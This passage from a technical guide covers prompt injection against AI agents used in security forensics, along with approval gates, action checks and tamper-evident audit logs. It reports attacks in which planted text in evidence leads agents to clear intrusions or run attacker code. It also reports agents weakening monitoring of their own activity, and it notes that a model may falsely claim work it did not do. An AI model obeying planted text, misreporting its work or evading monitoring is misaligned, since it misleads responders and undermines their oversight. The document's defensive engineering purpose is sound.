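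Researchers soon found ways past the check. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Claude Opus 5 that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published in August. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) reports that it worked in three or four of five runs, depending on the version. These samples are too small to give a general rate. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* demonstrates another attack, which made coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI run an attacker's code while checking a software library for security problems. That task resembles forensic work because the agent has to read files that someone may have written to deceive it.

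Even a test with an adaptive attacker can overstate a model's resistance, because the attacker may overlook the technique that works best. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker concentrated on one technique.

In the newest adaptive test, from November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attacker in 66% of scenarios. They also tested three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and each resisted the same attacker in only 1%. Even against the weakest attacker, these models resisted in 6% to 9% of scenarios after 150 attempts. Like the Gemini results, these figures are not forecasts, but they show a large gap between the best hosted model and the models that a company can run itself.

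This complicates the earlier advice to keep the most sensitive evidence on the company's own hardware. A local model protects the passwords in that evidence but is more likely to follow text planted in it. The company can still use one if it gives the model few tools and checks its conclusions more strictly.

Attackers also succeeded more often when they could read the target's reasoning. Against a medium-strength attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 73% of scenarios when its reasoning was hidden and in 61% when it was visible. The company should therefore keep the model's reasoning and case notes off any system the intruder may be able to read.

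None of these newer tests measured false findings. Breitinger and colleagues found no benchmark that tests whether planted text ends up in a forensic conclusion. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues judge the evidence comparatively strong for assistants that only read and diagnose, but they too list compromised evidence as a threat. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4o mini did on hostile logs, but how much better is unknown, so the company needs a procedure that still works when the model is wrong.

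### From field labels to a closed alert

Before the model reads any evidence, the software that collects it should label each field with its origin, for example "recorded by the firewall", "reported by the workstation" or "text chosen by an outsider". *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) proposes a similar division for cloud logs. Its design links events only through fields that the cloud provider determines, such as the credential and the source address. It would also shorten text supplied by a visitor, strip it of any special effect and clearly mark it before passing it to the model. The prototype links events in this way but does not yet include the protections for visitors' text.

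Labels in the prompt are only an instructed safeguard, and 75% of summaries were still vulnerable to Pandey and Bhujang's best attack when fields were marked. Labels are more useful to ordinary code, which can use them to decide which data may support a finding. For the scheduled task on the workstation, code could give the main model a neutral label, the times the task runs and the number of other endpoints with the same command. A separate model without tools could explain the command. The explanation should carry the same warning label as the command, because the planted text may have influenced it.

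Every finding should cite the raw records behind it, so that software can open each record and check that it contains the value the model reported. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite specific fields for any benign verdict. The company can also reject a benign verdict that rests only on fields the intruder could write. This rule would have stopped the conclusion about the triceratopses, because its only support was a note on the suspect's own disk.

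An analyst cannot tell from the model's citations what it left out. If the workstation has 140 scheduled tasks, software should list all 140 and require the model to give a verdict on each. The software can also show the analyst every task that appears on few of the other 1,999 endpoints, whatever the model concludes about it. Text inside a task cannot change how many endpoints have that task, but an intruder can evade the comparison by altering a task that every computer already has.

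An important conclusion also needs confirmation from a source the intruder does not control. The firewall or the company's DNS server could confirm a suspicious connection, and the login server, which checks passwords for the whole network, could confirm a login. A copy of the workstation's alert in the SIEM is not independent confirmation, because it came from the same sensor. If the intruder may have administrator rights across the network, the team can't rely on the login server either and needs another source, such as logs held by an outside provider.

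Suppose planted text hides the intrusion in 12% of the company's 20 hostile cases a year, the rate for gpt-oss-120B with the structured request. The model would wrongly clear

20 × 0.12 = 2.4

cases a year. If an independent source exposed 80% of those, about 0.5 a year would remain, or one every two years. The calculation assumes that fooling the model does not make the second source any less likely to reveal the intrusion. A skilled intruder will try to defeat both.

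A benign verdict from the model should therefore never be enough to close a serious alert. The company can enforce this by giving the model's account permission to add notes and raise an alert's priority, but not to close the alert or lower its priority. Analysts will then spend time on some false alarms that the model had correctly identified. The company could let the model close minor alerts and have a person examine a random sample.

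A finding that something is malicious also needs confirmation, because an intruder can plant text to misdirect the team toward a harmless program or a healthy server. The model may still isolate one workstation without approval. But before isolating a server or rebuilding a computer on the model's advice, the team should find at least one supporting record that the intruder could not have written.

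## Making human approval a real check

The company in the running example requires a responder's approval for several actions, including isolating a server and restoring a computer. Approval can fail in two ways. The model may act without it, which software can prevent, or a responder may approve something harmful, which software can only make less likely.

### What makes the gate enforced

A prompt that tells the model to ask before isolating a computer is only an instruction, which the system does not enforce. An approval typed into the chat is no better, because the model decides what the approval covers. If an analyst writes "go ahead and contain it", the model might isolate the workstation, a file server that the workstation contacted and every other computer the same user logged in to.

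Models that check other models make this mistake too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that checks Claude Code's actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

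An enforced gate ties each approval to one exact action. When the model requests an isolation, the executing service records the action, the endpoint's ID, every setting and a single-use number, then computes a hash of the record. The responder's application displays the record and, if the responder approves, signs the hash together with an expiry time, perhaps ten minutes later. Just before acting, the service recomputes the hash, checks the signature and expiry time, and marks the number as used. The service refuses to act if the hashes differ, which means the target or a setting has changed since the approval, or if the number has already been used.

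The hash has to cover what the action will do, not just its name. If the record only names a Velociraptor artifact, someone who can edit artifacts could change the query after the responder approves it, so the record should include a hash of the artifact's text. It should also list the target computers individually, because "all computers that contacted this address" might mean one workstation when the responder reads the request and 300 when the service acts on it.

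The responder needs to approve through a channel the model cannot use, such as an application on a separate device that requires a hardware key. A button in the analyst's desktop application is weaker, because a model with a tool for controlling that desktop could click it. The executing service should generate the text of the request from the record, because a model writing it could describe a server as a workstation. If nobody answers a request, the system should alert a second responder before letting the request expire without any action.

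This gate would have held every unapproved action in SOCpilot's plans, but an analyst would still have had to judge each one.

### A request to isolate the workstation

The permissions in the running example let the model isolate one workstation per incident without approval. A company that has only just connected a model would probably require approval for that isolation too. At 3:10 a.m., the responder on call might receive this request:

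| Item | What the responder sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Block all network connections except the one to the forensic server |
| Target | WS-0417 and its endpoint ID; an employee's workstation, not on the list of critical computers |
| Time limits | The approval expires at 3:20 a.m.; the isolation ends at 3:10 p.m. unless a responder extends it |
| Firewall's record | 40 connections to one outside address between 2 and 3 a.m. |
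| Workstation's record | No outgoing connections in the same hour (an intruder on the computer could have falsified this) |
| Text an intruder may have written | The full command of a scheduled task created at 1:52 a.m. |
| Model's opinion | Probably compromised, because the two records contradict each other |
| Cost of a mistake | One employee has no network access until someone releases the computer |
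| How to undo it | Press "Release" in this application or call the help desk; reconnecting takes about two minutes |
| Already isolated in this incident | No computers |

The raw records come before the model's opinion so that the responder can form their own view first. The responder should be able to open each record in full, and refusing should take no more effort than approving. The connection to the forensic server stays open because nobody could release the workstation remotely without it.

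### How often people stop a dangerous command

The largest test of this kind of approval comes from software development. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who worked in a test environment with a coding agent that asked for permission as it worked. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. They stopped the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's model-based check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

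The check blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people stopped six that the check allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands. If either the person or the check could veto a command, together they would stop six more, for a total of 943 (89.6%), a gain of about half a percentage point. People caught 13.6% of commands overall, and at that rate they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 that the check missed, instead of six. People and the check tended to miss the same commands, so a second reviewer added less than its own success rate would suggest.

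Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. This decline is known as approval fatigue. Fatigue cannot be the main cause of the failures, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in the session. Sending people fewer requests would help, but they also need a reason to read each one and enough evidence to judge it.

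The form of the request may also matter. In ordinary use, people reject only 3% of Claude Code's individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. This suggests that they read plans more carefully, though not necessarily that they notice danger more often, since they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach. The company could have the model submit one containment plan that lists every action and target, instead of eight separate requests. The executing service would run only the listed actions and treat any addition as a new request.

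People who tire of approval requests also find ways to avoid them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Responders on the third day of an incident would be tempted to do the same, so they should not be able to change which actions need approval.

The 13.6% figure is a poor forecast for a security team. The testers were coding in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own systems at risk, whereas a responder who isolates the wrong server has to explain the outage. Coding agents also ask for permission far more often than a model would ask to isolate a computer. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results when it announced that the check would become the default. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused.

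Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the check. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so they may have been doing different kinds of work. Even so, the company should not assume its own responders are much more careful than the testers until it has measured how they perform.

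### What a model-based check can judge

Anthropic's check receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It excludes the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something harmful, and tool output, where an attacker could plant text. These exclusions make the check harder to manipulate. It was one of the safeguards in the Trajectory Labs test, in which no attack on the newest Claude models succeeded.

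Not seeing tool output also limits what the check can evaluate in incident response. Suppose an analyst asks the agent to investigate one workstation and the agent then tries to isolate the payment server. The check can detect that this goes beyond the request, but not whether the payment server is compromised, because that evidence is in the tool output.

An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested it with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic's changes reduced its miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%.

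Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A company using the model can add an automated check that rejects requests that clearly exceed the task before they reach the human responder. The responder then has fewer requests to read but still decides on changes to servers.

### What practitioners worry about

Security staff describe a similar loss of attention in their own work. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. In almost every interview, over-reliance on the model received the highest risk rating. They mainly feared that a model would dismiss a real attack and an analyst would accept its verdict.

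One manager of a security operations centre predicted that an analyst would skip a review because the model works well, then skip more, until the model was making decisions that nobody chose to hand over. Others blamed time pressure and exhaustion, or said that people feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI system. One engineer observed that a model can give sound reasoning for a wrong answer, so explanations may make people trust its errors more. This is a good reason to show responders the raw records.

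Most of the practitioners wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. That would reduce missed attacks but produce more requests and more fatigue.

The practitioners disagreed about automatic containment. An analyst with more than 20 years' experience thought acting late was riskier than acting wrongly, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. An analyst at a managed security provider considered automated actions too risky. The manager who described the skipped reviews warned that isolating a critical server by mistake would disrupt the business, and had seen a model repeatedly flag the nightly backups as suspicious. They disagreed less than it seems, because the first analyst was thinking of a user account and the manager of a critical server.

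The interviews recorded opinions and did not measure performance. The researchers also gave participants a list of five risks to rate, including over-reliance, which may have made it more prominent. Most participants were from Western Europe, and people interested in language models were probably more likely to volunteer.

### The argument from speed

Advocates of autonomous response argue that an intruder can spread before anyone reads the approval request. The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) reports in its *2026 Global Threat Report* that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first computer, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. *Speed Wins When Identity Fails*, a report from the security firm ReliaQuest (Feminella and Keyes, 2026), gives an average of 34 minutes and a minimum of four minutes.

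Intruders also tend to strike when nobody is at work. Sophos (2026) studied 661 cases and found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours. Advocates can also cite the 1,053 testers. If the person who answers at 3 a.m. approves almost everything, the company has delayed its response for very little benefit. Computer Weekly reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also envisages agents that find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing a person to intervene.

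Later stages of an attack usually take longer. Sophos found that intruders needed 3.4 hours to reach the Active Directory server, which manages the accounts on a Windows network. Huntress (2026) reports that the average time to a ransom demand rose from 17 to 20 hours because ransomware groups spent more time avoiding detection and stealing data. These figures are compatible with CrowdStrike's, because an intruder can reach a second computer in half an hour and still need most of a day to do the worst damage. A team that misses the first half-hour can therefore often still protect the network.

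Detecting an intruder also takes longer than approving a response. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in investigations by the security firm Mandiant, intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before being detected. The median at Sophos was three days, partly because its figures include customers whose systems it monitors. After two weeks, waiting another 15 minutes for approval makes little difference, and isolating one workstation may do little more than warn an intruder who has already spread.

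Kutscher also reports a median of 22 seconds between one criminal group's break-in and the hand-over of access to a second group. This figure does not measure how fast attackers spread, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. Such hand-overs occurred in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. These hand-overs still support Kutscher's advice to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, because a more dangerous group may already have access.

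The evidence that people are too slow is weaker. ReliaQuest's *Threat actors achieve lateral movement in as little as 4 minutes* says containment takes four minutes or less with automation and "up to 16 hours" by hand. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*, a ReliaQuest executive calls 16 hours the average. ReliaQuest sells the automation, and neither figure shows how much of the delay comes from approval. A model that investigates in five minutes and then waits 15 minutes for a responder's approval would remove nearly all of a 16-hour delay.

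Fast isolation also helps only if the attack depends on the isolated computer. The *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (CrowdStrike, 2026) describes a group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. The group specialises in online services and single sign-on accounts, so isolating an employee's workstation would probably not have stopped it.

### Fifteen minutes for a workstation and for a payment server

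The company can compare the cost of waiting with the cost of a mistaken isolation. Let r be the probability that the alert is real, s the probability that a real intruder spreads during the wait, L the extra loss if that happens, and D the cost of isolating a healthy computer. Suppose that the responder always makes the right decision after 15 minutes, which favours waiting. Isolating at once is then cheaper when

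r × s × L > (1 − r) × D

If the alert is real, the company isolates the computer either way, so the disruption matters only when the alert is false.

To estimate s, suppose that intruders are equally likely to spread in any minute and take 29 minutes on average. The chance that one spreads within 15 minutes is

1 − e^(−15/29) ≈ 40%

This is probably too high, because CrowdStrike's average can include only intruders who did spread.

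The other values are illustrative. Half of the alerts are real. Isolating the workstation on a false alert costs $200 in lost work. Isolating the payment server on a false alert stops sales for an hour, which costs $10,000 a minute.

| | Workstation | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss if the intruder spreads (L) | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Cost of isolating a healthy computer (D) | $200 | $600,000 |
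| Expected cost of waiting 15 minutes | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected cost of isolating at once | $100 | $300,000 |
| Isolating at once is cheaper if the alert is real more often than | 0.25% of the time | 60% of the time |

The company should isolate the workstation at once even if only one alert in 400 is real. If intruders took 3.4 hours on average to spread, s would fall to about 7%, and immediate isolation would still be justified if one alert in 70 were real. The workstation decision therefore hardly depends on which speed figure is correct.

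For the payment server, waiting for approval costs less than automatic isolation, but only if someone answers in time. With half of the alerts real, the two costs are equal when s reaches 60%, after about 27 minutes. Leaving the request unanswered until morning would be worse than automatic isolation. If the company wants a person to decide about this server, it has to pay for someone to be on call at night, with a backup who receives the request if the first person does not respond.

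### The case for mandatory approval

The arithmetic leaves out several reasons for requiring approval. An intruder who can write false telemetry can trigger an automatic response. By making the payment server look compromised, the intruder could get the company to shut down its own sales without breaking into the server. A responder may also know something that isn't in the logs, for example that tonight's strange traffic comes from a planned move to new hardware.

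Someone also has to be accountable for the outage. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that customers hit by ransomware after a model's mistake would want accountability and would not care about the technology. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon quotes a maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. Deciding whether to stop sales to slow an intruder is political in this sense, because even a perfectly accurate detector could not determine how much lost business the company should accept.

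Defenders of approval can also dispute what Anthropic's study implies, because a responder who receives one request a year to take payments offline is unlikely to approve it out of habit. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

These arguments are convincing for a payment server but much weaker for an ordinary workstation, where a mistake does little harm and requiring a responder's approval mostly adds delay. According to DIGIT, NCSC advice similarly bases the level of human involvement on the consequences of an agent acting unexpectedly. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency is still developing its formal guidance.

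### Pre-approved containment

The company can also approve a narrow set of reversible actions in advance. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026), a framework for recording how much authority an AI agent has, includes a sample rule for isolating endpoints. An analyst approves every isolation at first. After three months of accurate isolations, the agent may isolate up to five workstations per incident without approval, but only after high-confidence detections. Isolating any server or a sixth workstation still requires approval from the head of incident response.

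Each isolation alerts the person on call, and the help desk can release a computer within minutes. Two false isolations in a quarter are grounds for restoring the approval requirement. The authority expires on a set date unless a named person renews it, and changing the model reopens the decision. The framework cites Rob Fuller's Standing Authority Matrix, which also pre-approves small, reversible actions, each with a named approver and a documented way to undo it.

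The framework classes an action as a deletion if the agent cannot restore the previous state in the same system without a saved copy. Isolating a computer doesn't count, because the agent can reconnect it, but stopping a program does, because the contents of its memory are lost. The framework advises giving an agent little autonomy to stop suspicious programs, since that memory may be the only evidence. Quarantining a file is also a deletion, because the file can be restored only from a saved copy, and only until the security product deletes that copy. The agent in the Mimikatz demonstration stopped programs and quarantined files without asking.

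In the running example, the executing service could enforce these caps:

- **Number:** one workstation per incident and three per day across all incidents.
- **Target:** no servers and no computers on the critical list.
- **Duration:** 12 hours, unless a responder extends the isolation.

The daily cap matters because an intruder could plant evidence that opens many incidents, each with its own allowance. With the cap, even a model that followed every planted instruction could cause only three false isolations a day, or about $600 in lost work at the earlier figure.

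The duration cap can return an infected computer to the network if nobody examines it in time. An isolation that starts at 3 a.m. on a Tuesday lasts until the afternoon, by which time a responder should have examined the workstation. On a Saturday, nobody may have looked at it by then. A company without weekend staff should let the isolation run until Monday and accept that some mistaken isolations will last longer.

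The other caps can fail too. If ransomware starts on 40 workstations at once, the model can isolate one and must wait for a person to approve the rest. An intruder could also use up the allowance by making three healthy computers look compromised, then attack from a fourth. So the service should alert the person on call whenever the model reaches a cap. The critical list may also be out of date, so a computer recorded as an ordinary workstation may run the warehouse's shipping labels.

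Isolating a computer can also have effects that releasing it doesn't undo. An intruder who notices that one workstation has disappeared may start destroying data on others. This risk is greatest when the intruder has been inside for weeks, so the company should suspend automatic isolation once responders have evidence of a wider intrusion and are planning to remove the intruder from every computer at once.

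*The Security Autonomy Matrix* recommends requiring approval for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, or setting tighter limits on the agent, when it reads text that an attacker may have written. Agents almost always read such text during incident response, so letting an agent act on one workstation without approval is a safer starting limit than five.

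## Keeping logs the model cannot alter

The executing service can enforce its caps only if it has an accurate count of earlier isolations. A responder who finds the workstation offline in the morning needs to know what the model did and what evidence it had. Both need a log that the model cannot change, even when text written by an intruder is steering the model.

### What another investigator needs

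Suppose the model isolates WS-0417 at 3:10 a.m., and four months later an insurer hires an investigator to determine whether the isolation was justified. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) lists three questions that ordinary logging tends to leave unanswered: what the model saw, why it chose a particular tool and whose authority it acted under. The model provider's records will probably not help, because they may have been deleted after 30 days or never kept. The company's own record should contain the following:

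| Item | What to record | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software | Exact model version, settings, application version and the tool list | An update or a reworded tool description can change the model's behaviour |
| Instructions | System prompt, the analyst's questions and the rest of the text the model received | Shows what the model knew and what limits it had |
| Tool call | Tool, every argument, time and account, including calls that a server refused | Shows what the model tried to do |
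| Raw output | The tool's full result, the filtered version that reached the model and the source label of each field | Separates an error in the evidence from an error by the model |
| Approval | The responder's name, the hash of the approved request and how often the service has acted on it | Shows who authorised the action |
| Effect | What the forensic server reported after the action | A request to isolate a computer may have failed |
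| Finding | The claim, the numbers of the records behind it and the person who accepted it | Lets the investigator check the claim against its evidence |

The log must record the output itself, because nobody can reliably repeat the model's work. The same input can produce a different answer, and providers retire old versions. An investigator can rerun an ordinary forensic tool on a saved disk image, but cannot repeat a query on a live computer that has changed since.

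When the model's input grows too long during an investigation, many applications replace the older parts with a summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which such summaries kept, on average, only 17% of the user's constraints. An analyst's early instruction to leave the payment server alone could therefore disappear before the model acts. The log should keep the original text, the summary and the time of the replacement.

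A single-use number does not always prevent an approved action from being repeated, because an agent that retries a task or resumes after a crash may obtain a new number and carry out the action again. The service that issues the numbers therefore has to record how many times it has acted on each approval.

The same paper tested how much these details matter. The researchers ran an agent system 240 times and planted a fault, such as a reused approval or a dropped constraint, in half of the runs. A log of tool calls alone revealed 20 of the 120 faulty runs. A full record revealed 118 and traced each fault to the right step, with no false alarms. Without the links between each piece of text and its origin, the share of faults traced correctly fell from 98% to 48%. The researchers designed both the faults and the record, so readers should not expect 98% from another system. The drop is more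 informative because it shows how much an investigator loses when the logged actions are not linked to what the model had read.

### Why the model must not write the log

A model that keeps its own log can leave things out by mistake, or because it followed instructions planted in the text it read. It also needs write access to the log, and general write access usually allows deletion. OpenAI reported in 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own activity.

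Ordinary code should therefore write each entry as the information passes through it. The company can do this in three places, and each has a blind spot:

- **The analyst's application** assembles the model's input, so only it can record everything the model received. But it runs on a desktop that the model's tools may be able to reach.
- **The gateway**, a server that every tool call passes through, can record calls and results on a machine the model cannot access. It does not see the rest of the model's input.
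- **The forensic server** records what actually ran, including requests from someone who stole the key and bypassed the gateway. It does not know which question or document led to a request.

Darinor recommends recording in the application because no other layer handles both the model's input and its tool calls. The application's log is the right one for reconstructing a decision, but the application cannot detect a request that bypasses it. The company should therefore record in the application, the gateway and the forensic server, and have a program compare the three logs. If the forensic server lists 41 queries under the model's account and the gateway lists 40, one query reached the server without passing through the gateway.

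All three should send their entries to a store where their accounts can add records but cannot edit or delete them. In Protocol SIFT's first version, the log records much of what the table lists, and robtlee73 writes that it includes the model version. But the agent can run terminal commands, so if its account owns the log files, it can rewrite them with one command.

### A chain of three entries

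An append-only store still has an administrator, and an intruder may steal that administrator's password. Each entry can include a hash of the previous entry, which makes changes detectable because an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one.

Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a string of 64 characters. A toy four-digit version multiplies the previous entry's fingerprint by 7, adds the time and the computer's number, and keeps the last four digits.

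| Entry | Event | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3:10, query on computer 417 | 7 × 0 + 310 + 417 = 727 | 0727 |
| 2 | 3:12, isolation of computer 52, a file server | 7 × 727 + 312 + 52 = 5,453 | 5453 |
| 3 | 3:14, query on computer 417 | 7 × 5,453 + 314 + 417 = 38,902 | 8902 |

The gateway sends the latest fingerprint (8902) and the number of entries to a separate store that neither the agent nor the log's administrator can change.

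Someone then edits entry 2 to hide the fact that the file server went offline, replacing computer 52 with 417. The entry now gives 7 × 727 + 312 + 417 = 5,818, which does not match the recorded fingerprint, 5453. If the forger changes that fingerprint to 5818, entry 3 gives 7 × 5,818 + 314 + 417 = 41,457, whose last four digits are 1457 instead of the recorded 8902. The forger can change that fingerprint too, making the chain consistent again, and the edit can then be detected only by comparing the log with the outside copy, which still holds 8902.

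In the toy version, it is easy to alter an entry without changing its fingerprint, for example by changing entry 2 to 3:11 and computer 53. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

The outside copy can be very small, since one hash covers all earlier entries. A cloud account with a different administrator and a write-once setting would be enough to store it. Some systems publish the hash. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes one that can post it to a public ledger. In tests with synthetic records, that system detected edited, deleted and reordered entries.

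### What the chain does not detect

A chain protects only the entries written to it. If the model reaches the forensic server without going through the gateway, the gateway records nothing and the log shows no gap. Numbering the entries does not help, because the gateway assigns each number as it writes the entry. The company can find such events only by comparing the log with another source, such as the forensic server's own records.

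The end of the chain is also vulnerable. If someone deletes entry 3, the last one, the first two entries still match each other. The outside copy exposes the deletion because it lists three entries. But if the gateway sends a copy only every ten minutes, an intruder can remove up to ten minutes of activity without leaving a mismatch. The gateway should therefore send a copy after every action that changes a computer, and at least once a minute otherwise.

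The chain preserves false statements exactly as they were written, whether the model claims to have checked all 140 scheduled tasks when it checked 90 or an intruder invents a sensor record. Planted text can also imitate the log's own labels. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which a single planted line defeated a simple check of where data came from in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to have code attach each result to the call that produced it and ignore any claims about origin inside the result.

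The logs can establish what the model did, but its explanations are its own account and may not match what produced the action. robtlee73 writes that Protocol SIFT's logs could show a court both what the system did and why, but an investigator should treat the model's stated reasons as claims to check.

Whoever controls the gateway can write false entries with valid hashes. The company should run the gateway on a dedicated machine with few administrators. If that machine is compromised, the company should distrust every later entry.

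### Stopping actions when logging fails

A log does not by itself prevent the model from taking a harmful action. If the model isolates the payment server, sales stop even if the log records the action accurately.

Logging can prevent harm if the executing service is built not to act without it. Before isolating WS-0417, for example, the service logs the planned action and waits for the log store to confirm the entry. It then sends the command and logs the result. If the store does not confirm the entry, the service alerts the person on call instead of sending the command. If the service crashes halfway, the log shows a planned action with no result, so a responder knows to check that computer.

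This rule costs little in ordinary failures. A store that is unavailable 0.1% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. With 20 hostile cases a year, one would begin during an outage about

20 × 0.001 = 0.02

times a year, or once in 50 years. An intruder will not leave this to chance, though. Disabling the log store, or flooding it with events until it is full, would also disable automatic containment. The company should reserve space for entries about actions and keep a second store that takes over when the first fails. Responders also need to be able to isolate a computer from their own accounts while both are down.

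The rule for read-only queries can be looser. If the model keeps running them during a logging outage, the gateway can store the log entries on its own disk and send them later. Findings from that period should carry a warning, because someone who controlled the gateway could have changed the entries before they were sent.

A log can also limit harm if someone reads it in time to reverse the action. This works if the model isolated a workstation, but not if it wiped a disk or leaked a password. It also fails easily. According to SANS, security software raised alerts during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but nobody on call was paged because the alerts had the wrong severity and came over a weekend.

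CISA had a similar experience in a recent incident. HSToday's *Lessons from CISA's Recent Cyber Incident* reports that the agency's security team had the logs it needed to investigate successfully. However, CISA learned of the incident from a security researcher, who notified the agency through a journalist.

The company can make timely review more likely by paging someone for a few events that ordinary code can recognise:

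- the forensic server runs an action that has no matching approval or cap
- a server refuses a request from the model's account
- the model is running but the log has received nothing for a minute
- the outside copy does not match the chain

The model itself cannot be the only reader, because the log contains the same planted text that may have misled it.

### Chain of custody and use in court

Chain of custody documents who collected a piece of evidence, who has held it since, and what each person did with it. For the workstation's disk image, it begins with the name of the person who made the copy, the time, and the image's hash. An AI model adds many more steps. Each step should be traceable to the image, so an examiner can go from a sentence in the report to the record number, then to the tool's raw output, and then to the image and its hash. The examiner can then run the same version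 of the tool on the image and compare the two outputs.

SANS suggests asking whether a team could prove that nobody had tampered with its evidence, or only say that it had found no signs of tampering. Hashes with an outside copy help prove that nobody tampered with the evidence after the team collected it, but they do not show that the workstation's records were accurate at that point.

In US federal courts, a judge decides whether to admit particular evidence, so no forensic product is "court-admissible" in advance. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires whoever offers an item to produce enough evidence that it is what they claim. Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person can certify in writing that a copy of electronic data is authentic, typically by comparing hashes, and usually need not testify. Rule 902(13) allows similar certification for records, which could include the gateway's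 log, if the electronic process that generated them produces accurate results.

These rules concern a log's authenticity, and an authentic log can still contain a wrong conclusion. Rule 702 requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A model's conclusion that WS-0417 was compromised would be hard to defend under this rule, because nobody knows how often the model is wrong on such evidence. In August 2025 a committee of the federal courts published a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. If adopted, it could take effect no earlier than December 2027.

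The safest course is to use the model to find evidence, then have a qualified examiner rerun the tools, reach an independent conclusion and testify to that. Nobody can rerun a live query, so in those cases the evidence depends on the log and on a second source, such as the firewall. Rules differ between countries, so the company's lawyers should review the log's design before an incident.

### What full logs cost and what they expose

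In the 240-run study, log records averaged only 524 bytes, and writing one typically took between 12 and 82 microseconds, which is negligible beside a model call that takes seconds.

Storing the text is more expensive if the company does it carelessly. Suppose an investigation takes 500 tool calls, each of which adds 2 KB to the model's input, and the application saves the whole input before every new call and after the last. The total is

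2 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 500) ≈ 250 MB

If the logger saves each result once and refers to it by hash, the same text takes 1 MB, and two records per call add about 0.5 MB. A thousand screenshots can take hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes.

Staff time will probably cost more than storage. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that in August 2023, 17 of 23 federal agencies were still at the lowest of four levels for event logging. Agencies cited staff shortages and technical difficulties. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) describes newer advice that agencies judge their logs by whether they can use them during an attack. The company could test its own logs by giving an analyst only the log from a closed case they did not work on and asking why the model isolated the workstation.

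Attackers would also want a complete log, because it contains every secret that the filter missed, the layout of the network and the responders' plans. Redacting the evidence before the model reads it reduces this risk, but the raw output still has to be stored somewhere. The company should encrypt the full text, keep it apart from the chain and record each time someone opens it. For short values such as user names, the chain should use hashes made with a secret key, like the pseudonyms in the evidence.

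Keeping the text separate also lets the company delete it. Privacy law may require the company to erase an employee's messages, but erasing an entry would break the chain. If the chain holds only a hash of the text, the company can delete the text and the remaining entries will still match. An investigator will see that something was there but can no longer read it, so the company should suspend deletion while a case or lawsuit is open.

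### The October 2026 practices

The most relevant official guidance is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for advanced AI systems. The guidance's ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, but the agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. A company that lets a model investigate for hours overnight comes close to that description.

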